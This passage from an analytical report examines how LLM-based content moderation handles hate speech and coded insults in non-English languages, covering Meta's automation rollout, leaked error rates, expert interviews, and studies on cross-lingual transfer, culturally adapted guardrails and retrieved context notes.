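As in the English tests, every model did worse on harmless posts that contained profanity. The annotators also disagreed more about these posts, which may explain part of the drop. Llama Guard 3 was the most robust model in the English tests but tied for last on these posts, so its advantage may not carry over to other languages. With a few labelled examples in the prompt, all five models caught more of the hateful posts without profanity, but four of the five wrongly flagged more of the harmless posts with profanity.

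None of these studies tests honorifics or blessings used as insults, in any language. The closest evidence comes from Hartmann and colleagues, who found that words such as "lucky" and "brave" helped hateful English texts pass as harmless. There is fairly good evidence that models misjudge expressions whose meaning reverses for English slurs and swearing, some for a few other European languages and Afrikaans, and very little for respectful or religious words that have become insults.

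## Deployed systems and the testimony of people who work on them

Researchers can rarely test the moderation systems that platforms run on live posts. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from company statements, leaked documents, and interviews with people who build the systems, work alongside them, or have had posts removed by them. This evidence is less controlled than an experiment, but it covers problems that benchmarks leave out, such as overworked reviewers and rules that make little sense after translation.

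### Meta's move to LLMs

Meta introduced LLMs gradually. In January 2025, it said they would give a second opinion on some posts (Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*). In a statement that May, the company said LLMs were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas" (WBHM, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*).

Meta announced the larger change in March 2026. It said its new systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier ones had covered about 80 languages. It also said they could adapt to cultural nuance, including regional code words and slang, which is the knowledge critics say LLMs lack. However, the announcement gives no accuracy figures for individual languages, and its test results are about matters that depend less on local allusions. For example, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation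 as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

The 98% figure is also easy to misread because Meta counted people, not languages. In their response, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and the Oversight Board's two other co-chairs took it to mean 98% of the languages spoken online, a much stronger claim. A Quechua speaker who also speaks Spanish could be among the 98% even if the systems couldn't process Quechua.

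Meta promised to deploy the systems only once they consistently did better than its existing methods. People would still make the decisions with the highest stakes, such as appeals against disabled accounts. By June 2026, LLMs had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta was aiming for at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. These figures come from a *Financial Times* report cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026).

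The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises the same report but dates the first figure to 2025. It adds that Meta trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers, so if those reviewers misunderstood a dialect, the models may learn their mistakes. It also says Meta recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. The two models may be weak in different languages, so a good test result for one would not guarantee the same for the other.

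### What a 13% improvement can hide

In November 2026, Meta told the *Guardian* that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more actual violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) contains the statement. Such a result would be an achievement, since a stricter threshold alone would not normally bring both gains.

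An average cannot show how any one language fares, though. In this invented example, people and models make the same 10,000 decisions.

| | Decisions | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,000 | 900 | 720 | −20% |
| Tamil | 1,000 | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |

The models make 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more in Tamil. With other numbers, Tamil could have improved more than English. The fewer decisions a language accounts for, the less it affects the total. If a language accounted for one decision in a thousand and its mistakes doubled, the overall improvement would shrink by about a tenth of a percentage point. An average over types of violation can also hide losses, since large gains on scams could outweigh losses on hate speech.

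Meta's statement also leaves out how often the people were wrong. A 13% reduction could take the error rate from 10% to 8.7%, or from 40% to 34.8%. The result also depends on how Meta chose the test posts and who decided the right answers. If a user or an older system had already flagged the posts, they would include few of the allusions that usually go unnoticed.

### What Meta's employees report

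The employees who spoke to the *Guardian* gave a much worse picture. According to Harrison Dupré's account, they said the systems had trouble with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often removed posts that broke no rule. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size, and users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. One employee called the situation "really a mess". An insider quoted in the *Financial Times* report also said that the models removed harmless posts or hid them from other users, and that such a fast rollout needed more oversight.

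Employees see cases that outsiders cannot, and two newspapers heard similar complaints. But staff mostly deal with failures, because nobody asks them to look at posts that a model correctly left alone. Harrison Dupré's account gives no error rates and does not name the languages. The employees may also resent the job cuts, and Meta has an interest in presenting the change as a success.

Their testimony is compatible with Meta's figures, since the systems could make fewer mistakes on average but more in some languages. Users could also be worse off with a more accurate system if nobody is left to correct its remaining mistakes.

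In Brazil's October 2026 presidential election, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta was restricting his accounts and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Wallace reports that the campaign cited comments calling Bolsonaro a "futuro presidiário" (future prisoner), which Meta's automatic translation had rendered as "future president". A classifier given only the English translation would have labelled the insult as support. Portuguese has plenty of text online, so such errors are not confined to low-resource languages.

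The example does not show that Meta's moderation relied on these translations. Meta blamed technical errors for the restrictions, but the electoral prosecutor's office doubted this because the errors differed between the candidates. In its reply to the court, Meta promised human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts, a safeguard that few users have the means to obtain.

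### The earlier record in Arabic and Hebrew

Meta's older systems show how much a global figure can conceal. Facebook once reported that, of the hate speech it acted on, its tools had detected 94.5% before any user reported it. The Middle East Institute objected that the company had not published success rates for individual languages. The figure also left out hateful posts in any language that nobody had noticed.

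A leaked figure for Arabic was much worse. According to the digital rights group EFF, internal documents from the whistleblower Frances Haugen, which EFF dates to 2020, showed that Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time.

EFF does not say what the 77% is a share of. It is probably the share of Arabic posts deleted by the algorithms as terrorist content that were harmless, which means a precision of 23%. It cannot plausibly be a share of all nonviolent Arabic posts, because most of those posts would have disappeared from the platform. If the algorithms deleted 10,000 of 10 million Arabic posts, 7,700 of the deletions would be wrong, but more than 99.9% of harmless posts would stay up. The leak is good evidence that Meta knew of a serious problem in one language, but without the underlying counts it doesn't show how many people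 were affected.

A 2022 review by the consultancy BSR examined whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta hired BSR after the Oversight Board asked for an independent examination. The review focused on May 2021, when fighting broke out between Israel and Hamas. BSR interviewed staff and affected users, and examined individual cases and internal data.

BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, after adjusting for the number of speakers, and apparently missed more violations in Hebrew. This was partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. BSR also thought the Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects, because Palestinian Arabic is less common and the training data probably contained mistakes by reviewers who lacked the necessary linguistic and cultural knowledge.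 Meta's new models also learn from reviewers' past decisions, so they could repeat such mistakes.

Some errors were much simpler. A worker at an outsourcing company copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. This hid the hashtag from search results, although people widely used it to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites.

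Part of the difference came from Meta's rules. Hamas governed Gaza, but Meta classed it as a terrorist organisation and banned praise of it, even for its work in government. As with the ban on *shaheed*, a model with perfect Arabic would still have removed posts containing such praise.

BSR could not say how large the bias was because no data existed on how much content in Israel or the Palestinian territories broke the rules, so there was no correct removal rate to compare with. BSR also considered Meta's internal data unfit for detailed publication, and stated that its findings were not an audit.

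In a final update on the review, Meta (2025) reported that it had fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations. Since November 2024, it has sent Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect. Meta expected this to reduce errors, but the update contains no measurements. The company also decided not to track how much hate speech targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, because it had other priorities. Sixteen months after the dialect system started, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside moderators.

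### Why more data may not be enough

The 22 interviews by Shahid and colleagues help explain how such failures arise. Six interviewees specialised in Tamil, six in Swahili, five in Maghrebi Arabic and three in Quechua, and two worked for companies that build moderation tools for Indian languages. Most were academics, but four had worked in trust and safety at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. The researchers interviewed each person in English for 40 to 60 minutes and sorted the answers by which stage of building a moderation system they concerned. They found some interviewees through others' recommendations, so the sample is not representative.

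All four languages have millions of speakers, and the interviewees blamed much of the data shortage on platforms that restrict access to posts. They said companies used poor substitutes, such as outdated Bible translations for Quechua. But Shahid and colleagues argue that more data alone would not solve the problem, because errors also arise at later stages.

Labelling can go wrong when the people doing it lack the relevant language or experience. A company had asked Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they did not understand. A Tamil specialist described comments such as "you are my sweetheart", which gig workers, usually men, would rate as harmless. Her team included women who had experienced harassment, and they recognised the comments as part of a wider pattern of abuse. If the same gig workers labelled ten times as many posts, a model would only learn their mistakes more thoroughly.

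Another problem is the way models split words into tokens. Most choose tokens by how often sequences of letters occur in the training text, which works well for English. The Quechua word *rimanqakuma* ("they will definitely speak") has three meaningful parts, for speaking, the future and emphasis. Splitting by frequency can cut across these parts, so the model does not learn what each one means. A Quechua linguist said that results improved significantly when her team split words by grammar instead. The interviewees also warned that adding more languages to a model of limited size can make it worse at all of them.

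Not all of this applies to LLMs, because the interviewees mostly described older models such as mBERT, and some of their examples involve steps that LLMs skip. In one example, software that reduces words to their roots turned a Tamil word for "nipples", common in sexual harassment, into "sprout". LLMs still split words by frequency, although a large model with more training text may be less affected by bad splits. The point about labelling applies to any model that learns from human decisions.

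Interviews are good at revealing causes like these, which error rates alone would not, though not how common they are.

### Translation in the review process

*Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), written for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), compares moderation in the same four languages. Over 18 months, the researchers interviewed users, moderators and company representatives, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries. The comparison builds on separate case studies, including CDT's (2024) study of Maghrebi Arabic. Elswah also co-wrote the study of the 22 experts, so the two projects are not fully independent.

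CDT's interviews confirm that some platforms judge posts from a translation. A representative of one social media company said it sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Moderators also had to review Tamil posts machine-translated into English without being told the original language. A moderator who knew that a post about a "shuttlecock" was translated from Tamil might suspect a second meaning.

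Translation also distorted the rules. Former Quechua moderators said their policy had been translated from English to Spanish to Quechua, and that it listed offensive expressions that were irrelevant in Quechua. They left some harmful posts up because the terms in them had no Spanish equivalent, so no rule clearly applied. Tamil users complained that platforms did not act on caste-based harassment because policies written in the United States did not mention caste.

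These conditions affect how to interpret Meta's comparison with human reviewers. Moderators told CDT that they handled 700 to 1,000 cases a day, which leaves 29 to 41 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. Their training usually lasted two weeks and relied on Western examples. An LLM given a Tamil post in the original could well do better than a hurried moderator given a machine translation into English. That would benefit Tamil speakers, but it would not mean that the model interpreted Tamil posts as well as a Tamil-speaking moderator.

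The survey shows large differences between the four groups.

| | Tamil | Quechua | Maghrebi Arabic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had posts removed or restricted | 58% | 42% | 41% | 22% |
| Worried about removals | 78% | 69% | 62% | 50% |
| Worried about hate speech | 82% | 77% | 77% | 76% |

Some of the removals in the first row were surely correct, so the row is not an error rate. Swahili speakers mainly attributed their removals to rule violations, while two-thirds of the Tamil speakers who had lost posts thought the platform wanted to silence them. Few removals can also mean that a platform misses a lot of abuse. Some Quechua speakers said they used Quechua for things that a platform would probably remove in Spanish.

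Elswah and colleagues also found that Meta, X and YouTube use mostly uniform rules worldwide, while TikTok adapts some of its rules to each region. TikTok allowed Kenyans to post about khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, but removed such posts from Tanzania. Its moderators often forgot which rule applied where. Prompt design could help, since a platform can easily insert the right country's rule into each prompt. It would not settle whether local rules are fair, and Elswah and colleagues warn that such rules can suppress speech about women's rights or LGBTQ+ people.

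JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, moderates Swahili posts according to the norms of each country and relies mainly on people who know the local context. Its users were largely satisfied, but it has only about three million, and the method would be hard to use on a platform the size of Facebook.

### What outsiders would need to check

In October 2026, the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* invited public comments for a report that will advise the whole industry. The Board asked how LLMs compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a post to a person, and how models can use context without bias or invented facts. It also asked what platforms should tell users and how outsiders could test and audit the systems, and it requested research on low-resource languages and on images, video and audio.

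The Oversight Board saw potential for better moderation in low-resource languages, but noted that LLMs still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. Before Meta's announcement, the Board had argued in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that the benefits of generative AI should reach users beyond English-speaking countries and the West.

The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so it may be able to check claims that other outsiders cannot. But confidential access does not let anyone else check the Board's conclusions. In March, Aswad and colleagues urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

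Shahid and colleagues want regulators to require platforms to include precision and recall for low-resource languages in their transparency reports. A single table with a row for each language would answer many of the open questions. To estimate precision, native speakers would relabel a random sample of the posts that the system removed. Estimating recall would also require a random sample of the posts it left up, and this sample would have to be larger because violations are rare. If one in 500 of the Swahili posts left up broke the rules, native speakers would have to read 5,000 posts to find about ten misses. Hate speech would need its own figures, because good results on scams could otherwise hide poor results on hate speech.

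Appeal results by language would be easier to publish, but they cover only people who know they can appeal and think it worthwhile. BSR found that penalties for wrongly removed posts stayed on the accounts of users who had not appealed. Appeals against removals also exclude hostile posts that the system missed.

To test the effect of translation, outsiders would also need to know which posts a platform had translated before moderating them. Elswah and colleagues recommend telling users whether a person or an automated tool made the decision, and whether the tool was trained on the post's language. Even with information about which posts were translated, comparing error rates for translated and untranslated posts could mislead, since a platform probably translates mostly from the languages its models handle worst. A fairer test, which Meta could run without publishing any posts, would put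 the same random sample of posts through the live system twice, once in the original language and once in translation, and have native speakers judge both sets of decisions.

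## Trials of native training data and retrieved cultural context

When a model misjudges posts in Persian or Korean, a platform can change the model's training examples or give it background on each post. Researchers have tried using labelled posts from other languages, rewriting English examples for other cultures, training a filter on one region's norms, and looking up context for individual posts, sometimes with people deciding the hardest cases.

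### Borrowing labelled posts from another language

In cross-lingual transfer, engineers train a classifier on labelled posts in one language and use it on posts in another. This can work because a multilingual model represents similar content similarly across languages, so some of what it learns from Arabic insults also applies to Persian ones.

*When Does Hate Transfer?*, published by the ParsHate team in October 2026, fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 8B on each of 14 languages and tested every copy on all 14. When tested on the language they were trained on, the fine-tuned models beat zero-shot GPT-4o in every case, by about 0.20 macro-F1 on average. The fine-tuned model scored 0.85 to GPT-4o's 0.45 in Urdu, and 0.75 to 0.67 in Chinese. Some of this gain probably reflects each dataset's labelling habits, and stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o.

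The table shows how models trained on seven of the languages did on Persian posts. Similarity compares each language's features, such as grammar, with those of Persian, and would be 1 for identical languages. The last column shows whether the training dataset's definition of hate mentions political views.

| Training language | Macro-F1 on Persian | Similarity to Persian | Definition mentions politics |
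|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 0.80 | – | Yes |
| Arabic | 0.80 | 0.78 | No |
| Indonesian | 0.79 | 0.58 | No |
| Turkish | 0.66 | 0.70 | No |
| English | 0.56 | 0.63 | No |
| Spanish | 0.50 | 0.61 | Yes |
| German | 0.45 | 0.64 | Yes |

The paper states that the Arabic and Indonesian models outperformed the Persian one, but the scores show a tie. Even a tie would be useful to a platform with no labelled Persian posts. However, the Persian model was trained on only 2,060 posts, compared with about 9,000 for each of the others, so a Persian post was as useful for training as several Arabic or Indonesian ones.

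The same team had reported a more striking result a year earlier in *Culture Matters in Toxic Language Detection in Persian* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2025). They trained Llama 3 on 8,050 posts in English, Arabic or Indonesian and tested it on Persian tweets. F1 for hate was 0.57 after training on English, 0.81 on Arabic, 0.86 on Indonesian and 0.93 on Arabic and Indonesian together, but only 0.62 on Persian.

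That last comparison is unfair because the Persian model labeled tweets as hate, violence, vulgarity or neutral, while the others only labeled them as hateful or not. In the same study, GPT-3.5's F1 for hate rose from 0.54 to 0.72 when it had two labels instead of four. The easier task could therefore explain most of the apparent advantage over Persian data, but it cannot explain why Arabic and Indonesian did so much better than English, since all three had the same task.

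### Whether culture explains the effect

Bokaei and colleagues attribute the difference to culture, because Iran has more in common with Arab countries and Indonesia than with English-speaking ones. In a later study, they treat this as a hypothesis and measure three other factors. Across all pairs of languages, transfer scores had a rank correlation of 0.46 with linguistic similarity, 0.35 with overlap in collection periods, and −0.19 with difference in dataset size.

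Language similarity, posting dates and training set size do not explain the Persian results. Indonesian is less similar to Persian than English is. The Indonesian posts date from 2018, before the Persian posts, while the English collection overlaps in time with the Persian one. The Indonesian and English training sets were about the same size.

Differences in how the datasets define hate do not clearly explain the results. The Persian dataset counts attacks on people's political beliefs as hate, while the English one describes hate mainly as dehumanising minorities. But the German and Spanish definitions also mention politics, and models trained on those languages did worst of the seven. The Arabic and Indonesian definitions do not mention politics. Annotators may still have applied the definitions differently from how they were written.

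Shared topics are harder to rule out as an explanation. In the 2025 study, the English data dealt mostly with sexual orientation and ethnic groups, while the Persian and Arabic posts often attacked people over religion or politics. Topics do not fit the results perfectly either, since the Indonesian data contained little political hate and still worked as well as the Arabic data. Neither study measured how much the topics overlapped. To separate topics from culture, researchers would need English and Indonesian posts on the same subjects, labelled by one team using one definition.

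If topics explain the effect, a platform could get the same benefit from English posts about religion and politics, which are easy to find. If culture explains it, the platform would need data from the region.

Some cultural knowledge did not transfer from other languages. One tweet attacked Islam and ended with a Persian idiom, "the same soup and the same bowl", meaning that nothing ever changes. Models trained on Arabic, Indonesian or both missed it, but every version that also had Persian data caught it. All the models missed a tweet about "scoundrels" that relied on a string of names, including Dey, Sina and Najmieh, which an Iranian would recognise as hospitals in Tehran. These are single examples, but they suggest that data from other languages teaches a model more about what abuse generally looks like than about what a particular reference means.

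Adding more languages to the training data can also lower scores. When the researchers trained one model on all 14 languages, its macro-F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.64 on Persian and from 0.78 to 0.62 on Malay. Training only on groups of languages that had transferred well to one another raised the scores to 0.83 and 0.80. However, the researchers chose the groups using scores on the same test posts, which favours those groups. As a check, they left each language out of its group's training data. For the group that includes Persian, the results are identical to those with the language included, even in their standard deviations, which suggests a mistake in the paper.

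The 2025 study also translated the Persian training tweets into English. F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.57 for hate and from 0.57 to 0.35 for vulgarity, where the exact wording matters more. But the researchers do not mention translating the test tweets. If those stayed in Persian, part of the drop came from training in one language and testing in another.

### Rewriting English examples for other cultures

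English has far more labelled safety data than any other language. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, describe a way to convert it without human annotators. They work at the chip company Nvidia, and their system is a guardrail model for chatbots. The process has four stages:

1. An LLM separates examples tied to a particular culture from general ones, such as a question about how to rob a house.
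2. A second LLM rewrites the cultural examples in English for a target culture. A request for another joke about Jews becomes a request for a joke about Sardars, a term for Sikh men, in the Indian version. Four models then judge whether the new text is safe, and the researchers keep it only if the majority verdict matches the original label.
3. Google Translate converts the examples into eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Thai.
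4. Software translates them back into English and drops those whose safety label has changed. An LLM also rates the quality of the translations.

This produced 386,661 examples in nine languages. Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with different parts of the process switched on. The scores are F1 for detecting harmful text, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Training data | Average F1 |
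|---|---|
| English only | 0.63 |
| Plus translations | 0.80 |
| Plus cultural rewriting | 0.81 |
| Plus examples of users trying to trick a chatbot | 0.81 |
| Plus the final quality filter | 0.82 |

Translation, used here as a cheap way to create training data in many languages, brought nearly all of the improvement, 17 points against one for cultural rewriting. Rewriting helped slightly more on requests that the process had marked as cultural, raising F1 from 0.93 to 0.95. But PolyGuard, a guardrail model built without such rewriting, also scored 0.95 on those requests. On chatbot answers in the cultural group, Joshi and colleagues' final model outscored PolyGuard (0.94 against 0.86), but their model had already scored 0.93 before any rewriting.

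The benchmarks may understate the value of rewriting, since few of their examples came from the communities themselves. The rewriting was also often shallow. GPT-4o rated its quality 3.74 out of 5 on average, and the researchers noticed that the LLM sometimes returned a text unchanged or made only superficial changes.

A deeper limit is that the process starts from English examples. It can replace one target of a joke with another, but it would not produce an expression that has no English counterpart, such as "shuttlecock" as an insult to Muslim women. The filter also discards any example whose label changes in the rewrite, as when "dawg" is friendly in the American version and disrespectful in the Kenyan one. This protects the data against bad rewriting, but it also keeps out expressions whose meaning reverses between cultures.

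### A filter for one region's norms

Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) built FanarGuard at the Qatar Computing Research Institute to check chatbot answers in Arabic and English. It starts from norms instead of English safety data. It scores each answer from 1 to 5 separately for safety and for fit with Arab culture, and an operator can choose a threshold for each score. In the paper's example, a chatbot says that frog meat is safe to eat. The answer is harmless by ordinary safety standards but conflicts with dietary norms in many Arab societies.

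The researchers took their topics partly from complaints by users of Fanar, an Arabic chatbot. LLMs then wrote about 22,000 questions on those topics and answered them under instructions to reflect either Arab or Western values. A panel of LLM judges scored the answers, and the researchers kept the lowest cultural score any judge gave, which makes the filter stricter. After they added existing safety data and translated everything with Google Translate, they had about 468,000 question-and-answer pairs with safety scores and 434,000 with cultural scores. Some pairs had both.

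The benchmark built to test the filter has 1,008 questions, most of them from chats in which users had complained about the answer. Two annotators in Egypt and one in Sudan scored 1,448 answers. The table compares their scores with those of the LLM judges and the largest version of FanarGuard. The intraclass correlation is 1 when raters fully agree and about 0 when their scores are unrelated.

| | Average error, in points | Intraclass correlation |
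|---|---|---|
| One annotator against the other two | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| One LLM judge against the annotators | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| FanarGuard against the annotators | 0.79 | 0.54 |

FanarGuard's scores were as close to the annotators' average as the annotators' scores were to one another, which is impressive for a model with 4 billion parameters. It was also competitive on ordinary safety benchmarks, but it did worse than the annotators on correlation. A filter can keep its average error low by giving many middling scores without getting better at telling acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. The comparison also slightly favours FanarGuard, because the average of three people is a steadier target than the average of two.

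The weak point is the LLM judges, which agreed closely with one another on cultural questions but poorly with people. FanarGuard learned from their scores, and on new examples from its own dataset it missed the judges' scores by about 0.4 points, half its error against human scores. It agreed with people better than a single judge did, perhaps because combining several judges cancels some individual mistakes, though it cannot correct mistakes they all make.

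The scoring instructions also give full marks to an answer that "reinforces or upholds family, religious, and social values" and the lowest score to one that supports views that conflict with them. The topics include male guardianship, inheritance and leaving Islam. A filter trained on these scores may penalise an answer that defends equal inheritance for women, a view that some people in Arab countries also hold. Fatehkia and colleagues deliberately left out differences between Arab communities and concentrated on contrasts with the West. That may suit a company that wants its chatbot to avoid offence, but a platform that applied the same scores to users' posts could silence people who disagree with the majority.

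### Cultural notes and human review

Another option is to look up what a post refers to. *LLM-C3MOD* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) combines retrieval with human review to moderate Korean comments. GPT-4o picks out expressions that may need explaining, searches the web and writes a factual note, without judging whether the comment is offensive. Three copies of GPT-4o then read the comment with its note and vote on that question. A unanimous vote is final. Otherwise, three people who do not speak Korean read an English translation with the same note, and the majority decides.

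An earlier trial showed why outsiders need notes. Two graduate students, from Indonesia and Germany, judged 16 translated comments and got 56% right. Neither knew what the Northwest Youth League was. Both thought a call to "root out pro-Japanese collaborators" was offensive, but Koreans widely condemn people who cooperated with Japan's colonial rule. Not recognizing the League is a lack of knowledge, whereas the disagreement about collaborators is partly a difference in norms. A note can explain the Korean norm, but the reader must also agree to apply it.

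The researchers tested the full system on 171 comments, chosen because each required some knowledge of Korean culture. It got 78% right, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone. The three models disagreed on only 28 comments, so people had 83.6% fewer comments to review than if they had reviewed them all. The system would add human work for a platform that already leaves these decisions to an LLM.

Most of the improvement came from comments that no person reviewed. The system made about nine more correct decisions than GPT-4o alone on the 143 comments where the models agreed, and about two more on the 28 that went to people. On those 28, the people's majority vote was right 75% of the time, compared with 43% to 61% for the individual models reading the same notes.

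Agreement among the models did not reliably show that they were right. Of the system's 38 mistakes, 31 were on comments where the models were unanimous, and no person saw any of those comments. The original Korean annotators had disagreed about 17 of the 31. Among the comments the models decided, they were wrong on 45% of those the annotators had disagreed about and 13% of the rest.

Park and colleagues also measured the effect of notes directly. With the notes, accuracy rose from 22% to 61% for people and from 67% to 92% for GPT-4o. But the test used only 12 comments, and the people judged each one twice, first without the note and then with it. In the main test, accuracy on comments that required factual knowledge fell slightly, from 78% to 75%. GPT-4o may already have known many of the facts. Accuracy rose from 69% to 78% where the difficulty was Korean attitudes, and from about 66% to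 80% where it was internet culture. (The paper gives 60% as the starting point for internet culture, but its breakdown implies 66%.)

The notes also depend on GPT-4o identifying what needs explaining. It would probably look up an organisation with an unfamiliar name, but it is less likely to look up an ordinary word such as "shuttlecock". Even if it did, the search would mostly return pages about badminton.

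### Explanations from the people targeted

Web searches favour what people have already written about, and minorities may not have written much about themselves in public. In *Mod-Guide*, Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) had the model search explanations from community members instead. Over a month in late 2024, 22 participants in Bangladesh shared posts that they found insensitive and explained why. Half were Hindu and half were Chakma, the country's largest Indigenous group. The researchers collected 132 examples, mostly of remarks that the Bengali Muslim majority tends to see as harmless. When GPT-4 assessed a post, it could retrieve the most similar passages from this collection.

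The community's explanations changed at least some of GPT-4's decisions. One post told people who wanted the army out of the Chittagong hills, where most Chakma live, that they did not know what they were talking about. GPT-4 found nothing hurtful in the post on its own, but called it dismissive when given the explanations. An expert from an Indigenous community, who knew the history of violence in the region, thought the second answer was more accurate.

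Other answers from Mod-Guide missed the worst part of a post. One writer refused to help guard Hindu temples and told readers to call him if the idols needed breaking. Mod-Guide criticised the post's disrespect for idol worship and suggested friendlier wording but did not mention the offer to break the idols, which a platform might well treat as incitement. In a post about Indigenous women, it flagged an outdated word for ethnic minorities but not a sexual obscenity.

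In the study by Das and colleagues, two experts reviewed answers to ten posts, and 15 people said which of five moderator roles, such as teacher or judge, gave the most useful feedback. Statistical tests showed that retrieval changed the wording of the answers, but not that it improved them. The researchers do not report an accuracy rate or how much human work the system would save.

The test posts also came from the collection that the system searched, so it could retrieve the explanation written for the post it was judging. A fairer test would use new posts. It would also include harmless posts, because every entry in the collection explains why something is offensive, and a system that uses these entries may learn to flag everything.

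Mod-Guide and FanarGuard would protect different people. Some Indigenous people in Bangladesh eat frog and may take offense when members of the majority call this wrong. FanarGuard's scores would favor the critics. Adding culture to a model therefore requires deciding whose culture to add, even within one country.

### Which errors each remedy repairs

The remedies address different parts of the problem, and none covers all four sources of error.

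| Remedy | What it mainly repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from a related language | Limited knowledge of how abuse looks in the region | Idioms and references specific to one language |
| Rewritten and translated English examples | Poor performance outside English | Expressions that English lacks or uses differently |
| A filter for one region's norms | Rules that differ from the majority's | Hidden meanings, and dissent within the region |
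| Web notes and human review | Missing knowledge about a particular post | References that the model does not notice, and unanimous mistakes |
| Explanations from a minority | Knowledge and views that the majority lacks | Expressions that nobody has explained yet |

Translation still loses meaning in several of these trials. The rewritten examples and FanarGuard's Arabic data were both translated with Google Translate. Annotators who checked about 200 of FanarGuard's pairs rated the translations 4.49 out of 5 on average, but one translation had turned "euthanasia" into "medical abortion". The human reviewers of Korean comments also read them in translation, in a language that was not their first. Only training on original posts and classifying posts in their original language avoids this loss completely.

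Retrieval is the most promising remedy for new allusions because a platform can add a note the day an expression appears. Retraining takes longer, but it can change how a model interprets thousands of posts for which nobody would think to write a note. A platform could combine the two by also training the model on the notes. The evidence for notes so far is promising but comes from small tests.

### What training data would have to contain

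Most training examples should be posts that people wrote in the language, chosen without relying on a list of slurs. Translated data can teach a model the basics cheaply, but the Persian idiom and the greater value of each Persian post suggest that it cannot replace original posts.

A label marks a post as hateful without explaining why, so the model trained on ParsHate had little basis for interpreting references that were rare in its training data. A context note could explain the event or person, who uses the expression, and against whom. Park and colleagues' rule of separating the facts from the verdict is worth copying because a platform could then change its policy without rewriting the notes.

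**Minimal pairs** are posts that share an expression and differ only in how the writer uses it, such as "shuttlecock" in a remark about badminton and in an insult. The 2025 Persian study did not use them. To get more training data, the researchers collected 3,291 tweets that contained words from a list of 604 toxic terms and labelled each tweet according to the word. This raised F1 for hate from 0.60 to 0.75 for ParsBERT, a small Persian model. But the model also began to label jokes as violence, including a playful tweet about walking in the rain until the other person caught COVID and died. Pairs of serious and joking uses would have given the model examples of the same word with different labels.

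Each post in a training dataset should have labels for its dialect or region and for where its annotators come from. Without these labels, nobody can tell which communities the model has learned about, because a dataset labelled "Arabic" may consist largely of one country's posts. The labels would also let a platform send a post to a suitable reviewer.

The collection should continually receive new posts, each with its date, because code words go out of use, as *madoadoa* did in Kenya. Bokaei and colleagues warn that some terms on their list may lose relevance as people forget the events behind them. Old notes should stay in the collection because people sometimes revive old expressions.

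### What the data costs and what it risks

Finding implicit hate takes a lot of labelling. ParsHate's 10,000 tweets include only about 100 hateful ones with a cultural or historical reference. At that rate, finding 1,000 would mean labelling 100,000 tweets, which would take three annotators 2,500 hours in total at 30 seconds per tweet. Park and colleagues paid each participant 10,000 won (about US$7), roughly South Korea's hourly minimum wage. At US$7 an hour, the labelling would cost less than US$20,000, a small sum for a large platform, though fair pay for such work would be higher.

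Explaining an example takes much longer than labeling it. The 22 participants in Mod-Guide each supplied six examples in a month. They were not doing it as a job, but at their pace, collecting 1,000 explained examples in a month would take about 170 people. A platform would also have to repeat the work for other dialects and keep the examples up to date. For a small language, finding enough suitable people may be harder than paying them.

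Annotation can also harm annotators, who read abuse for hours. Those who understand the abuse best often belong to the group it targets. None of the six studies measured the psychological effects. A few Mod-Guide participants stopped contributing or never became active, but the paper does not give a reason. Fatehkia and colleagues found that discomfort with sensitive questions was one reason their annotators disagreed, so distress may also affect label quality.

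Some annotators also risk retaliation. In Bangladesh, rumours on social media about insults to Islam have set off attacks on Hindus, and a Hindu who explains why a popular post is offensive could become a target. Das and colleagues used secret groups and removed identifying details from the posts, but in a small community, neighbours could still recognise someone from a story about their own experience. In a country whose government punishes critics, a dataset explaining coded jokes about its leaders would also help the police understand the jokes.

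A platform can limit these dangers by storing notes without names, letting annotators skip posts and paying for counselling. It could also spare annotators from reading attacks on their own group, but it would then lose many of the people who can explain those attacks.

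## How benchmarks and evaluations would have to be built

A platform that adds native training data or context notes still has to test whether they helped. Many multilingual tests consist of translated English examples. A native benchmark instead contains items that people wrote or posted in the language and that community members labeled.

### What translated test items miss

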